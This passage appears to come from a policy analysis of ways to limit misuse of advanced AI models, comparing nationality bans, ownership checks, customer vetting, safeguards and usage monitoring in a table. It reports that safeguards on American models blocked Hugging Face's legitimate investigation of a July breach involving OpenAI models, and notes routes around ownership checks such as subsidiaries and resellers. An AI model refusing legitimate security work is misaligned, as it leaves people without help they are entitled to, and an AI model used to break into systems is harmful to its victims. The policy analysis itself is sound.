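Uren (2026) went further than the signatories in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing on June 26 that open models had already closed the gap. That was premature, because tests of Kimi K3 in July still showed a wide gap in writing complete attacks, but his argument was much stronger by December. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote in early July that the cutoff had inconvenienced Chinese developers but "did not slow them down". She was writing within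 days of the order's end, too early to measure its effect, but the order lasted only 18 days, which is very little time to slow anyone.

### Nationality bans and narrower tools

A government or developer that wants to prevent misuse can look at a user's passport, employer, owners, requests or pattern of use. Consider a Chinese laboratory with a thousand false accounts, an American criminal in Ohio, and a Canadian who tests security for a bank in Toronto:

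| Tool | Chinese laboratory | American criminal | Canadian tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality ban | Stops it only if identity checks are strict | No effect | Blocks access |
| Ownership check | Stops it only if the real owner comes to light | No effect | Allows access |
| Customer vetting | Probably stops it | Probably stops them | Allows access if the bank qualifies |
| Safeguards | Block dangerous answers, but others can still train a model | Block most dangerous answers | Block some legitimate work |
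| Usage monitoring | Can detect coordinated questions | Can detect an attack, perhaps too late | Allows access, with less privacy |

A nationality ban is the least effective option for delaying misuse, because it reliably stops only the Canadian user, who poses the least risk. Its main advantage is that a government can impose it quickly, without judging each customer individually.

An ownership check, such as Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned companies, is more precise, but a Chinese company can get around it by keeping its stake in a subsidiary at 50% or buying access through a reseller. The check therefore works best when someone also vets the customer.

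Vetting suits powerful models with few safeguards, but it takes time and favors well-known organizations. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* also objects that people compiling a list of a few hundred approved organizations can't predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI models broke into in July, had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Faster emergency vetting would have helped, as would safeguards that better distinguish an investigation from an attack.

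Nationality and residence make more sense as criteria for people who handle the model weights, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy. Even then, checking each employee's background would be more precise than a rule that treats a Canadian safety researcher and a Chinese intelligence officer alike.
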